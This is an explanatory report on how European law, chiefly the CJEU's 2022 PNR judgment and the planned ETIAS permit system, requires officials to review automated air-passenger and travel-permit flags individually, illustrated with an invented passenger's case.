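# Human review of automated traveller risk scores: what an individual, non-automated assessment requires in practice

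## How travellers are flagged by computer and where a person steps in

Governments in Europe and North America use computer programs to check international air passengers, often before the aircraft leaves. The programs compare each traveller's details with lists of wanted people and with patterns that officials associate with crime, and flag some travellers for attention. Applicants for travel permits go through similar checks. In the European Union, the law requires an official, called the reviewer in this report, to examine each positive result by non-automated means before an authority acts on it. This examination is called the individual review.

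### Booking data and the two automated checks

Air passenger checks use passenger name record (PNR) data, the booking data that an airline holds on a passenger, such as name, itinerary, contact details and means of payment. Airlines first collected this data for their own business. In *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, the legal scholar Elif Mendos Kuşkonmaz (2026) traces how police came to use it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States made a voluntary arrangement mandatory for every airline flying to or from the country, including foreign ones, which conflicted with European data protection rules. European governments soon wanted their own scheme. The Madrid bombings of 2004 made the idea more urgent, and after the Paris attacks of 2015 the EU's institutions hurried the legislation through. The EU adopted the PNR Directive in April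 2016 and gave member states until May 2018 to put it into national law.

The directive covers flights between the EU and the rest of the world, and member states may extend it, within limits, to flights inside the EU. It is meant to fight terrorist offences and serious crime, but the system processes the data of every passenger on a covered flight, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), called this a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic".

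Each member state has a passenger information unit, a national office that receives the PNR data, runs two automated checks on it and reviews the results.

One check compares travellers' data with databases of persons and objects, such as stolen passports, that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. This is a search for something already known. For example, if a warrant exists for a particular man, the unit checks whether he is on the flight.

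The other is a comparison with pre-determined criteria, which are fixed combinations of booking or travel features that officials choose in advance to mark passengers for review. In an invented example, a unit has learned from past seizures that drug couriers on a certain route tend to book less than two days ahead, pay in cash and stay for under 72 hours. The program then marks every booking on that route with all three features. Before the program ran, no authority had any reason to consider the people it marks. Kuşkonmaz says this pre-screening distinguishes PNR processing from ordinary police cooperation, in which authorities exchange information about a possible investigation. Only officials can change the criteria, because the Court has ruled out self-learning systems that could alter the criteria or their weights without human intervention.

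The two checks go wrong in different ways, and the difference matters a good deal for the reviewer.

Most errors in database comparisons come from mistaken identity. Suppose the police want a Daniel Novak, born in 1961, for fraud. A student of the same name books a flight to Vienna, and the program returns a positive result. The alert and the booking are both accurate, but they concern different people. A reviewer could tell them apart in a minute with a date of birth or passport number, but the booking record may contain neither, because an airline collects what it needs to sell a seat.

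A traveller can be correctly matched to a database entry that is itself wrong. *Travel intelligence*, an account of EU border profiling by the civil liberties group Statewatch, points to many errors and omissions in the EU's databases and to deliberate abuse of Interpol's. Officials, especially in Turkey, have reported people's passports as lost or stolen to stop the holders travelling on them. Comparing birth dates would not expose such an error, because the traveller's details match the entry. The reviewer would have to doubt the alert itself, which is much harder for an official who sees only what another country has entered.

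When pre-determined criteria flag an innocent traveller, the error is usually in the inference from the booking details to crime, not in the traveller's identity. Suppose a woman is flagged because she booked the day before, paid in cash and planned to stay for two nights. Those details are correct, but she was travelling because her mother had fallen ill. Checking a database entry cannot clear her, because the flag isn't based on one. The reviewer can only look for an ordinary explanation in the booking or in other information the unit may lawfully consult, and may well find none.

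### From the booking to the airport

The path from a ticket to a police officer at the gate has several steps, and the reviewer stands in the middle of it.

1. The airline sends its PNR data to the passenger information unit, a day or two before departure and again once boarding has closed.
2. The unit's program runs both checks on every passenger. A positive result that no person has yet looked at is a hit.
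3. A reviewer in the unit examines the hit. If the reviewer finds that it concerns the wrong person, or that nothing supports the suspicion, the hit should go no further.
4. A hit that the reviewer has examined and confirmed as needing action is a match. The unit passes it to a competent authority, which is the police, customs or border body that decides what to do with the traveller.
5. Officers of that authority may question the traveller, search the luggage, make an arrest, watch without intervening, or do nothing.

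Official texts do not always use different terms for a hit, which is the result of the automated check, and a match, which a reviewer has confirmed. The Court's own summary of its judgment uses "positive match" for the unreviewed result. The reviewer's job is to decide which hits become matches. If every hit became a match, this third step would only add delay. The Court noted that a fairly substantial number of travellers were wrongly marked in 2018 and 2019, and held that the suitability of the whole system depends essentially on the human verification working properly.

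According to Kuşkonmaz, after a flight lands the unit also stores the data, answers requests from national authorities and from Europol, the EU's police agency, and creates new criteria for later automated checks. Reviewers' decisions could therefore help show which criteria keep flagging the wrong people, if the unit writes down the reasons and somebody reads them.

### ETIAS, the planned EU travel permit

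The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will move the check from the flight to an application the traveller makes beforehand. It applies to visitors who need no visa for a short stay, including Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians. The Government of the Netherlands counts 59 visa-exempt countries and 30 European destinations. The permit will cost €20 and last for three years or until the passport expires. It will not guarantee entry, because border guards will still check the passport and other entry conditions on arrival.

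Statewatch describes three automated checks that each application will go through. The system will compare the applicant's details with EU databases, Europol data and two Interpol databases. It will also check them against a new watchlist of people suspected of terrorist or other serious offences, and people whom the authorities have reasonable grounds to believe will commit such offences. The EU's existing database of alerts takes priority, so in practice the watchlist is for people when the evidence against them is too weak for an ordinary alert.

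The third check is the ETIAS screening rules, a profiling algorithm that compares applications with risk indicators for security, illegal immigration and epidemic disease. A central office at Frontex, the EU's border agency, will write the indicators using information from member states and statistics on matters such as past travel and refusals. An indicator may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupational group, but the legislation forbids basing one solely on sex or age. The EU plans similar rules for visa applicants that omit level of education and add purpose of travel and the countries of destination and first entry.

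These characteristics are coarser than the features in a PNR, which can include something the passenger did, such as paying cash for a ticket the day before a flight. An age range, a city and an occupational group describe thousands of people and don't show what any one of them has done. An innocent applicant who fits the indicator will have little evidence in the application to rebut it.

Officials expect most answers to arrive within minutes, some within four days, and some only after 14 days if the authorities ask for more documents or 30 if they want an interview, according to *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry* in the travel magazine AFAR. If the automated checks produce a hit, officials in a member state will examine the application and decide whether to grant the permit.

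ETIAS is not yet in operation, and its start date has slipped repeatedly. In December 2025 eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, was still preparing for a launch by the end of 2026. ETIAS depends on another new system, the Entry/Exit System, which replaced passport stamps with digital records and biometric data. That system came into full operation in April 2026 and led to queues of several hours at some airports. In August the EU dropped the late-2026 start date for ETIAS. *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*, in the French newspaper The Connexion, reported that the official website had replaced the old date with a promise to announce a new one several months ahead. Beyza Binnur Donmez (2026) reported the postponement on 12 August in *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*.

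Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has since told member states that ETIAS would start in 2027, in a letter sent before the October meeting of EU leaders, according to the Serbian newspaper Kurir in *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*. The explanatory text of a Polish government bill gives the second quarter of 2027, the daily Rzeczpospolita reports in *Polska włączy się do unijnego systemu informacji o podróży ETIAS*, but that is one member state's planning assumption. The Commission has said only that it will fix the date once all the conditions are in place. In early December 2026 The Brussels Times still described ETIAS as a planned system in *EU plans new digital travel app to cut border queues, boost security*. Nobody has therefore seen a reviewer handle a real ETIAS hit. The evidence on ETIAS consists of legislation and plans, whereas passenger information units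 have been reviewing PNR hits for years.

### The United States and Canada

The North American systems work similarly. US Customs and Border Protection receives booking and passport data from airlines and runs them through its Automated Targeting System, which compares travellers with watchlists, law enforcement records and rules describing suspicious travel. Officers at a national centre review the results and can arrange an inspection on arrival or advise the airline not to board the passenger. The Canada Border Services Agency compares passenger data with "scenarios", combinations of features much like the European pre-determined criteria, and its officers also read passenger lists themselves. An officer who finds enough cause for concern issues a "target", which sends the passenger for closer examination at the airport. Both countries also require electronic permits for visa-exempt visitors,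 the American ESTA and the Canadian eTA. *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, published by Narcity, presents ETIAS as their European counterpart.

### Hits, scores and mistakes

Many systems said to produce traveller "risk scores" give no numerical score and only report a hit when a booking meets the criteria. Canada once scored air passengers, but later replaced that method with scenarios. Numerical scores give a reviewer some indication of which case to open first, such as a 95 before a 52, and an office can raise its threshold when it has too many cases. A hit alone allows neither. However, a hit on written criteria can come with its reasons, such as the route, form of payment or length of stay. A reviewer can check these against the facts of the booking, which is not possible with a score alone.

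These checks can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a traveller whom the system flags but who is not involved in the activity it is meant to detect, such as a student who shares a name with a wanted fraudster. A false negative is a traveller who is involved but whom the system does not flag, such as a courier who books a month ahead, pays by card and so fits no pattern. Individual review can correct false positives but not false negatives, because the reviewer sees only flagged travellers. A careless reviewer can also add false negatives by dismissing correct flags.

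The base rate is the share of all travellers whom the check is meant to find. If five of the 100,000 passengers who use an airport in a week are carrying drugs, the base rate is one in 20,000. With a rate that low, even a fairly accurate program will flag far more innocent passengers than couriers, because almost all passengers are innocent.

The last two terms, override and automation bias, concern the reviewer's conduct. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the machine's result, as when the reviewer sees that the wanted man is over 60 and the passenger is 19, and discards the hit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's result without weighing other available information, as when a reviewer has both birth dates on the screen and confirms the same hit anyway. An override can be a mistake, since the discarded hit may have been right, and confirming a hit is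 no sign of bias if the reviewer looked and found good grounds. The log may show the same entry whether the official studied the file for 20 minutes or pressed a button after five seconds.

Sending a hit to a person before it reaches a police officer therefore settles very little, because it leaves open what that person must do with the case and when doing so helps.

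## What European law requires of the person who reviews a flagged traveller

The legislation requires an individual review but gives little detail on how to carry one out. Most of the detail comes from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which worked out between 2017 and 2022 what the reviewer must look for, what the office must provide and who can check the outcome.

### How the rule developed

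The reasoning is older than automated passenger checks. In 2006, the Court ruled against Spain for refusing a visa and entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens, solely because Germany had entered alerts on them in the Schengen Information System, a shared European database. François Biltgen, one of the judges who later decided the passenger case, describes the ruling in a 2024 speech, *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*. The alerts gave no reasons, and Spanish officials should have used further information from Germany to verify whether the two posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, had argued that automatically adopting an alert delegates the decision to whoever issued it, and that an unlawful alert would then cause fresh breaches in every country that followed it. The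 ruling concerned relatives of EU citizens, who have special rights of entry, so it doesn't cover every traveller.

In Opinion 1/15, the CJEU (2017) applied similar reasoning to automated checks when it examined a draft agreement on sending PNR data to Canada, whose border agency used the data to assess passengers before they landed. The draft already barred Canada from basing seriously harmful decisions solely on automated processing. The Court explained that some errors are unavoidable because the programs work with unverified data and with models that officials set up in advance (paragraph 169). Officials must therefore re-examine each positive result individually, by non-automated means, before adopting a measure that harms the passenger, and the measure may not rest "solely and decisively" on the automated result (paragraph 173).

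The Court did not elaborate on the word "decisively", but its ordinary meaning seems to rule out approval by an official who opens a file and finds nothing in it beyond the program's result. The official has taken part in the decision, so automation was not the sole basis, but it was still the decisive one.

In 2020 the CJEU extended the rule to phone and internet data in *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, a case about French and Belgian surveillance laws. Paragraph 182 closely follows the wording of Opinion 1/15 and adds an example of a harmful measure: starting to collect a person's traffic and location data in real time. A person under such surveillance would normally not know about it, so the duty to review doesn't depend on a visible consequence such as an arrest. This matters for air passengers because officers may respond to a match by watching the traveller without intervening.

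The PNR Directive, adopted in 2016, had its own version of the rule before either ruling. Article 6(5) requires the passenger information unit to review every positive result individually to verify whether a competent authority needs to take action under national law. Under Article 6(6), the unit may pass on a passenger's data only case by case and after this review. The review thus comes earlier than in Opinion 1/15, because the unit must finish it before police or customs receive the data, whatever they then decide to do. Article 7(6) prohibits those authorities from basing a decision that significantly affects someone only on the automated processing.

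None of these articles explains what the reviewer should look for. The answer came from a lawsuit by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, which asked Belgium's Constitutional Court in July 2017 to annul the Belgian PNR law. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* notes that Belgium lets associations challenge a law directly, without an affected person as claimant. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the CJEU, whose *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in Case C-817/19 upheld the directive, but only by reading many limits into it.

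The legal scholar Christian Thönnes argued in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022) that the Court should have struck the directive down instead, because some of those limits have no support in the directive's text. Most of the reviewer's duties are in the judgment, so an official who read only the legislation would miss them.

### What the reviewer must find out

Under paragraph 177 of the CJEU's judgment, the reviewer decides whether a hit becomes a match.

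Paulo Reis is flying from São Paulo to Brussels. The program flags him under the drug-courier pattern from the earlier example, because his record shows a ticket issued yesterday, a cash payment and a return flight within 72 hours.

Under paragraph 203, the reviewer must identify false positives "as much as possible". The program tested three features, but the directive covers 19 categories of booking data, including the travel agency, the baggage, the other names on the booking and every earlier change to the record. The reviewer opens the change history and finds that Reis first reserved his trip five weeks ago and paid by card. The airline cancelled that flight, and a travel agency issued a new ticket yesterday and entered the payment as cash. Both the late booking and the cash payment resulted from the cancellation.

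Other innocent passengers will be less lucky, because their records contain no explanation. One might have appeared in the airlines' field for general remarks, but in paragraphs 135 and 136 the Court restricts what units may receive from that field to details about children travelling alone. This protects passengers from the notes that airline staff write about them, but it also means that a remark such as "travelling to a funeral" should never reach the reviewer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, stresses in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) that units must delete any such surplus data on receipt.

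**Reasonable suspicion.** The CJEU held in paragraph 204 that the unit must not pass on a hit if, after the review, it has nothing capable of giving rise to a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime "to the requisite legal standard". The reviewer doesn't have to prove the passenger innocent, and a case without grounds for suspicion stops even if nobody can explain the booking. For Reis, the only part of the pattern left is a three-day trip, which thousands of business travellers make.

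Paragraph 206 requires the reviewer to verify "whether and to what extent" a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in a covered offence. The EDPB applies the suspicion standard both to the facts behind the targeting before the program runs and to the individual result afterwards. On this reading, a hit isn't enough to establish suspicion, even when the criteria are good. A unit could argue that it is enough, because paragraph 198 already requires criteria that target people whom officials might reasonably suspect of such an offence. But then the reviewer would only need to check that the program had read the booking correctly. Neither the Court nor the Board specifies how much evidence a reviewer needs beyond the pattern, which leaves units some room to require little.

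The suspicion must concern terrorism or serious crime. In paragraph 157, the CJEU held that the offence must also have an objective link with air travel, even if only an indirect one, and that this should be checked in particular during the individual review. Drug trafficking by air easily meets these requirements, so this check would not have helped Reis.

Individual review could help a traveller whom the program finds in a database of wanted people. Suppose the alert is for fraud. Fraud is on the PNR Directive's list of serious crimes, but it counts only if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the Court warned in paragraph 151 that this threshold can still cover ordinary crime. If the suspect is flying abroad to escape prosecution, the Court recognises an indirect link between the crime and air travel in paragraph 156. If the fraud has nothing to do with the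 journey, the unit may not use the PNR system for it. A reviewer who only compared names and birth dates would not consider these questions. The EDPB wants units to examine the link before running a check and again at the individual review. It also requires facts and evidence for the link, since a police officer's subjective expectation is not enough.

**Discriminatory results.** The reviewer must also rule out discrimination, including indirect discrimination. Under paragraph 197, even neutrally worded criteria may not put people at a disadvantage because of, for example, their ethnic origin or religion. Suppose the travel agencies that take cash on Reis's route mostly serve one ethnic community. The cash feature would then flag members of that community far more often than other passengers. The CJEU held separately in paragraph 204 that the unit may not pass on a result if it has reason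 to believe that the automated processing leads to discriminatory results. Reis's own file is unlikely to reveal such a pattern, so his reviewer would need figures on everyone the criteria flag.

In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Janneke Gerards doubts that human review offers much protection here. Officials also think in stereotypes, and paragraph 199 lets them build criteria from their experience of how offenders travel, so review may replace one risk of discrimination with another. Gerards puts more trust in the procedural safeguards around the review, such as objective criteria, documentation and access for courts and supervisory authorities. That seems right, at least for indirect discrimination, which shows up in totals that a reviewer of individual files doesn't see.

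The Court made clear at the end of paragraph 203 that all of this also applies to database hits. It also limited the unit to databases of people and objects sought or under alert (paragraph 188) and required objective and non-discriminatory grounds for entering a person in them (paragraph 190). A reviewer who suspects that a passport was abusively reported stolen therefore has a legal reason to question the alert itself. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, doubts in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that any police database can meet the non-discrimination requirement.

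### What the office must provide

In paragraph 205 of the judgment, the CJEU required member states to set clear and precise rules that guide reviewers and lead to a uniform practice within the unit. Paragraph 206 requires each unit to set objective review criteria, which the Court justified by the large number of false positives. At least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The criteria must enable the reviewer to check whether the suspicion is justified for the individual and whether the automated processing discriminates.

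These review criteria guide the official who decides whether a passenger's selection under the pre-determined criteria was justified. For Reis's pattern, a useful criterion might require the official to read the change history before confirming any hit that depends on a late booking.

The Court offered no such examples. Thönnes found no review criteria in the judgment, and he finds it hard to imagine any that would work with so many false positives. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), he and Niovi Vavoula doubt that officials can engage meaningfully with thousands of false results, and note that the Court left member states to write the rules with little guidance.

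Their complaint about the missing guidance is fair, but their doubt that any criteria could work is a bit too strong. An official following a simple instruction would have cleared Reis. Passengers whose records contain no explanation are harder, because review criteria can help an official decide where to look but can't supply missing information. In those cases the unit has to rely on the rule in paragraph 204 and drop the hit, which takes some confidence because the official might be dismissing a real courier.

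In paragraph 180 the CJEU also held that the unit, its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority must all have the material and human resources they need for their reviews. It gave no figures, such as a maximum number of cases per reviewer, but a state that gives two officials a thousand hits a day would find it hard to claim that it had met this duty.

Under paragraph 207 the unit must document all processing in the advance check, including the individual review, so that it can monitor itself and others can verify that it acted lawfully. Article 13(5) of the directive lists only more general items, such as the names of staff and the requests from other authorities. For Reis, the file should show what the reviewer examined and why they did not take the hit further. Article 12(5) lets the unit store a negative result to avoid repeating the mistake, for as long as it holds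 the underlying booking data. If Reis rebooks at short notice next month, the unit may be able to clear him more quickly.

Written reasons also inform the regular reviews of the pre-determined criteria that paragraph 201 requires to reduce false positives. If reviewers repeatedly dismissed hits because of "airline cancellation", for instance, that would show that the late-booking feature needs changing.

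### What happens after a bare approval

Suppose a hurried official had handled Reis's case, seen a late ticket, a cash payment and a short stay on the screen, and confirmed the hit. The three features are in the record, but the official would have confirmed only that the program read the booking correctly. The official would not have opened the change history, asked whether the facts support a reasonable suspicion, or considered whom the cash feature tends to flag. The link with air travel would have been sound only by luck, and the log would contain only a time and a user name.

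Customs officers in Brussels receive the match and plan to take Reis aside and search his luggage. The CJEU held in paragraph 208 that the competent authority, here the customs officers, must take the result of the individual review into consideration and, "where applicable", give it preference over the automated result. Biltgen leaves out "where applicable" in his speech. The court probably included the phrase because the two results often agree. If they conflict, for instance because the program flagged a passenger on two grounds and the reviewer rejected one, the human finding prevails.

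That rule depends on the reviewer having made a substantive finding. In Reis's case, the customs officers would be giving preference to the program's result under an official's name. Paragraph 209 partly remedies this by requiring the authority itself to ensure that both the automated processing and the individual review were lawful. Customs should therefore ask the unit for its reasons, though an officer with 40 minutes until the plane lands might not do so.

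Reis misses his connection and wants to complain. Under paragraph 210, the authority must ensure that he can understand how the criteria and the programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. It does not have to show him the criteria themselves at this stage. The same applies to the review criteria, so he should also learn in general terms how an official was supposed to check the hit. If he sues, paragraph 211 entitles the court to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the pre-determined criteria and how the programs apply them. Reis must also be able to examine this material unless state security is at stake.

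The documentation duty protects careful reviewers as well as travellers, because a proper file would let the judge compare the reviewer's reasons with the booking. If the file recorded only an approval, the judge would have very little to compare, and the unit would struggle to show that it had carried out the review at all.

All of this assumes that Reis knows about the match. He might guess after a search, but not if officers only watched him collect his suitcase. Thönnes and Vavoula think paragraph 210 implies a duty to notify people after a confirmed match, but note that neither the directive nor most national laws expressly impose one. The EDPB recommends clear regulations, with procedural safeguards, to balance the authorities' interest in secrecy against the traveller's rights. It doesn't say when an authority must tell a traveller who is unaware of the match.

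### Why the Court rejected self-learning systems

The need for a meaningful review also lay behind the ban on self-learning systems. The CJEU's main argument, in paragraph 194, is about wording: the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which rules out a system that can change its own assessment "without human intervention or review". Paragraph 195 adds an argument about the reviewer, which runs as follows:

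1. The directive requires an official to review every hit and decide whether it supports a reasonable suspicion and whether it is discriminatory.
2. To decide this, the official has to know why the program flagged the passenger.
3. Artificial intelligence can be so opaque that nobody can find out why.
4. The official could then only accept or reject the hit blindly, so the review would be redundant.

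The argument depends on the second premise, though the Court didn't state it. The same opacity could leave a passenger without an effective remedy, since nobody can show that a result was discriminatory without knowing what produced it.

A reviewer needs the program's reasons for most hits on criteria, though not for every hit. In a case of mistaken identity, an official could ignore the reasons, examine the passenger afresh and drop the case if nothing suspicious turned up, because a birth date may settle the matter. This works less well when the passenger was flagged for matching a pattern. Reis's reviewer looked at the change history because the late booking was part of the reason for the hit. If the program had returned only "high risk", the reviewer would have faced 19 categories of data with no idea which of them mattered, and no way to judge whether the program had treated one group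 of passengers worse than another.

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling bans. Access Now, a digital rights group, reads it broadly, as banning self-learning systems in the steps that lead to automated profiling of passengers. Thönnes reads it more narrowly, as excluding systems that change their criteria without human involvement and systems too opaque for an effective remedy. He thought in 2022 that this might cover most of the AI software then available. But a system that gives satisfactory reasons, or one whose training includes human intervention, could fall outside the ban, and he warned that security agencies might get round it by choosing the right product. Gerards finds paragraph 194 ambiguous and concludes that machine learning may help set the criteria only under very strict conditions. *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance* had read the Advocate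 General's earlier advice in the case, on which the Court relied, as excluding "at least some" machine-learning systems.

The disagreement arises because the two paragraphs have different targets. Paragraph 194 is about systems that change themselves, while paragraph 195 is mostly about systems that nobody can understand. Three examples show where this matters:

- A program adjusts its own weights after each flight, with no official involved. Every reading excludes it.
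- Officials train a model, test it and then freeze it. It no longer changes, so it may satisfy paragraph 194, but it can be just as opaque as before.
- Analysts use machine learning on old bookings to find possible patterns, and officials turn the useful ones into written criteria. The program that screens passengers contains only those written criteria.

The narrow reading fits the wording of paragraph 194 better, because the Court described a particular kind of machine learning when it could have banned all of it. The written criteria in the last example also have some support in Article 6(2)(c) of the directive, which lets units analyse PNR data to create or update criteria. But a unit using the frozen model, which has stopped learning, would still have to explain its hits to reviewers, travellers and judges under paragraphs 206, 210 and 211. If it couldn't, it would breach those duties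 even if paragraph 194 did not apply.

### How ETIAS divides the review

Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, which sets up the EU's planned travel permit, provides for two stages of human review. If the automated checks produce no hit, the system issues the permit without human review. If there is a hit, the application goes first to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex.

Under Article 22, the Central Unit has 12 hours from receipt of the application to verify whether the applicant's data correspond to the data or risk indicators that triggered the hit. If they don't correspond, staff delete the false hit, and the system issues the permit automatically unless another hit remains. If they correspond, or if doubts remain, the application goes to the National Unit of the responsible member state for manual processing.

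The Central Unit's check is useful against mistaken identity but can do far less about the screening rules. Suppose Reis has a Brazilian passport and applies for a permit, and a risk indicator combines his age range, city and occupational group. The Central Unit will find that he is 34, lives in São Paulo and works in sales. That confirms the hit is accurate but doesn't establish whether he poses a risk.

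The National Unit decides that question under Article 26. It must refuse the permit if the Schengen Information System lists the applicant's passport as lost, stolen or invalidated, or contains an alert refusing the applicant entry. For other database hits, including those in Interpol's database of lost and stolen passports, it must assess the risk and decide whether to issue the permit. A false report to Interpol by a hostile government therefore need not lead to a refusal.

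Under Article 26(6), the National Unit may never decide automatically on the basis of a hit on a risk indicator. The unit must assess the security, immigration and epidemic risks individually in every case. An official who refused Reis only because he fitted the profile would breach the article, even if the official had opened the file and signed the refusal.

ETIAS has a clear advantage over the PNR review because the National Unit can ask the applicant for more information or documents and, exceptionally, invite the applicant to an interview. Reis, for example, could send a letter from his employer. A PNR reviewer works from the booking and whatever else the unit may lawfully consult, and the passenger can't explain himself until an officer has stopped him at the airport. A refused ETIAS applicant also receives the grounds for the refusal and can appeal in the country that made the decision,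 whereas a PNR match may remain secret.

In the passenger judgment, the Court was interpreting the PNR Directive, so the duties it set out don't apply directly to ETIAS. But it based that interpretation on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds ETIAS officials. Thönnes and Vavoula argue that many of the Court's standards concern risks common to all systems that search large sets of data for unknown threats. No court has yet considered a refusal under the screening rules, but one that did would have good reason to ask for objective review criteria and documented reasons.

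### How far national laws have followed

Article 24 of Belgium's PNR law, the law at issue in the judgment, set a deadline for the review but gave the reviewer no test to apply. The version then in force, which the CJEU quoted, required the unit to validate positive matches within 24 hours of the automated notification. After validation, the service behind the match had to take further action without delay.

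The Belgian unit also included staff seconded from the police and the intelligence services. The directive permits secondment from competent authorities, and such officials may well know more about the offences concerned, but they may also be reviewing hits for the services they will return to. Belgium later drafted a new law to implement the judgment. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* criticises the draft law for interpreting the Court's conditions very flexibly.

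Germany's Passenger Data Act (*Fluggastdatengesetz*) of 2017 requires the Federal Criminal Police Office, which serves as the German passenger information unit, to review hits individually. It also requires each pattern to contain both features that raise suspicion and features that dispel it, so that the program excludes some innocent passengers. The Court adopted a similar requirement for the whole EU in paragraph 200 of its judgment. Under such a rule, the pattern that flagged Reis might have included an exception for rebooked tickets, and no reviewer would have needed to review his case. However, the Act is more specific about the patterns than about the review. An exception also helps only with explanations that officials anticipated.

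In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the EDPB reported that some member states had begun to adapt but that the EU as a whole still showed a "substantial lack of implementation efforts". It urged member states to change both their practice and their laws, and reminded the European Commission of its responsibility to monitor them. Its recommendations deal with third parties' data, the link with air travel, flights inside the EU, travellers' rights, storage periods and independent prior review. Prior review is the approval that police normally need from a court or independent authority before they can search stored PNR data, and does not cover the examination of a new hit. The EDPB offered no model criteria for that examination, so the units still have to write their own.

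## When human involvement counts as more than approval of a machine's result

The duties in the CJEU's passenger data judgment are part of a wider body of law on automated decisions. Much of this law applies only to a decision "based solely on automated processing", a category that still includes decisions where an official's involvement is only a formality. Regulators and courts have therefore had to decide how much a person must contribute for a decision to fall outside it. Their tests also bind police and border authorities, though not always under the same law.

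### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, though only the last is of much use to a border authority.

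Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an office cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve the machine's results as a formality. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), explains that the involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

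Paulo Reis, the passenger from the earlier example, booked late and paid in cash because of a cancelled flight. His reviewer has authority if she can drop the hit. She is competent if she knows why the program flagged him and can read a booking's change history. She has considered the relevant data only if she opens that history, because she can't tell from the three features that triggered the hit what caused them.

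Police work falls outside the GDPR. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU adopted alongside the GDPR in 2016, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. EU or national law may authorise such decisions, but must then give the person at least a right to human intervention. The directive has no exception for consent or contracts.

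| Who acts | What they decide | Rule on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger information units and police | Whether to confirm a PNR hit and act on the match | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11, through national law |
| ETIAS National Units | Whether to issue a travel permit | GDPR, Article 22 |
| ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex | Whether a hit concerns this applicant | Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, Article 24, the equivalent rule for EU bodies |
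| UK police | Measures against suspects | Data Protection Act 2018, sections 50A to 50D |
| UK visa and permit officials | Whether to let someone travel | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D |

For air passengers in the EU, the PNR Directive's mandatory review is stricter than Article 11, because a member state can't authorise automatic transfers and offer human review only afterwards. The general tests still help establish whether a review took place at all.

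Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated decisions only if the consequences are serious enough. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, addressed this threshold in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice on software that selects tax returns for checking. It advised that having to supply more information or undergo an ordinary, foreseeable check does not normally affect someone significantly. An unannounced home visit triggered by the software alone might, as might sharing the details of people marked as risks with other authorities or repeatedly investigating someone because of one old selection.

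By that reasoning, two extra questions at the passport desk would usually fall below the threshold. Reporting a passenger to customs as a possible drug courier would probably meet it, as would searching their luggage on every later trip.

### When the score is already the decision

The guidelines focus on the person at the end of the process. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU considered whether the decision might have been made before the process reached that person.

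A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw a gap in the law. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

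The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to a Dutch government document published by the Staten-Generaal, the national parliament, a decision can therefore be automated even if a human takes the final step.

Passenger checks have a similar gap, because the customs officers who meet Reis at the gate don't know how the unit's program works, and the unit doesn't decide whether to search him. If the reviewer between them confirms nearly every hit, the hit in effect determines the outcome. The judgment concerned the GDPR and a private company, but Article 11 uses the same key phrase, and the court's reasoning doesn't depend on the decision being about money.

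The meaning of "strongly" is less clear. The answer was easy in SCHUFA's case because a low score almost always led to a refusal. An office that confirms 60% of its hits would be much harder to judge, because the percentage doesn't show whether reviewers are examining each hit carefully or discarding obvious errors of identity and approving everything else.

### What Dutch and British regulators look for

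The most detailed guidance comes from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and the final version in July. The draft covers both Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, so it is meant for police forces as well as banks and employers.

The authority breaks the general test down into questions about daily work. It asks whether reviewers have or can get more information than the algorithm had, whether they could make the decision without the algorithm, and how many cases they must finish in a day. It sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it regards less time as a sign of less meaningful involvement.

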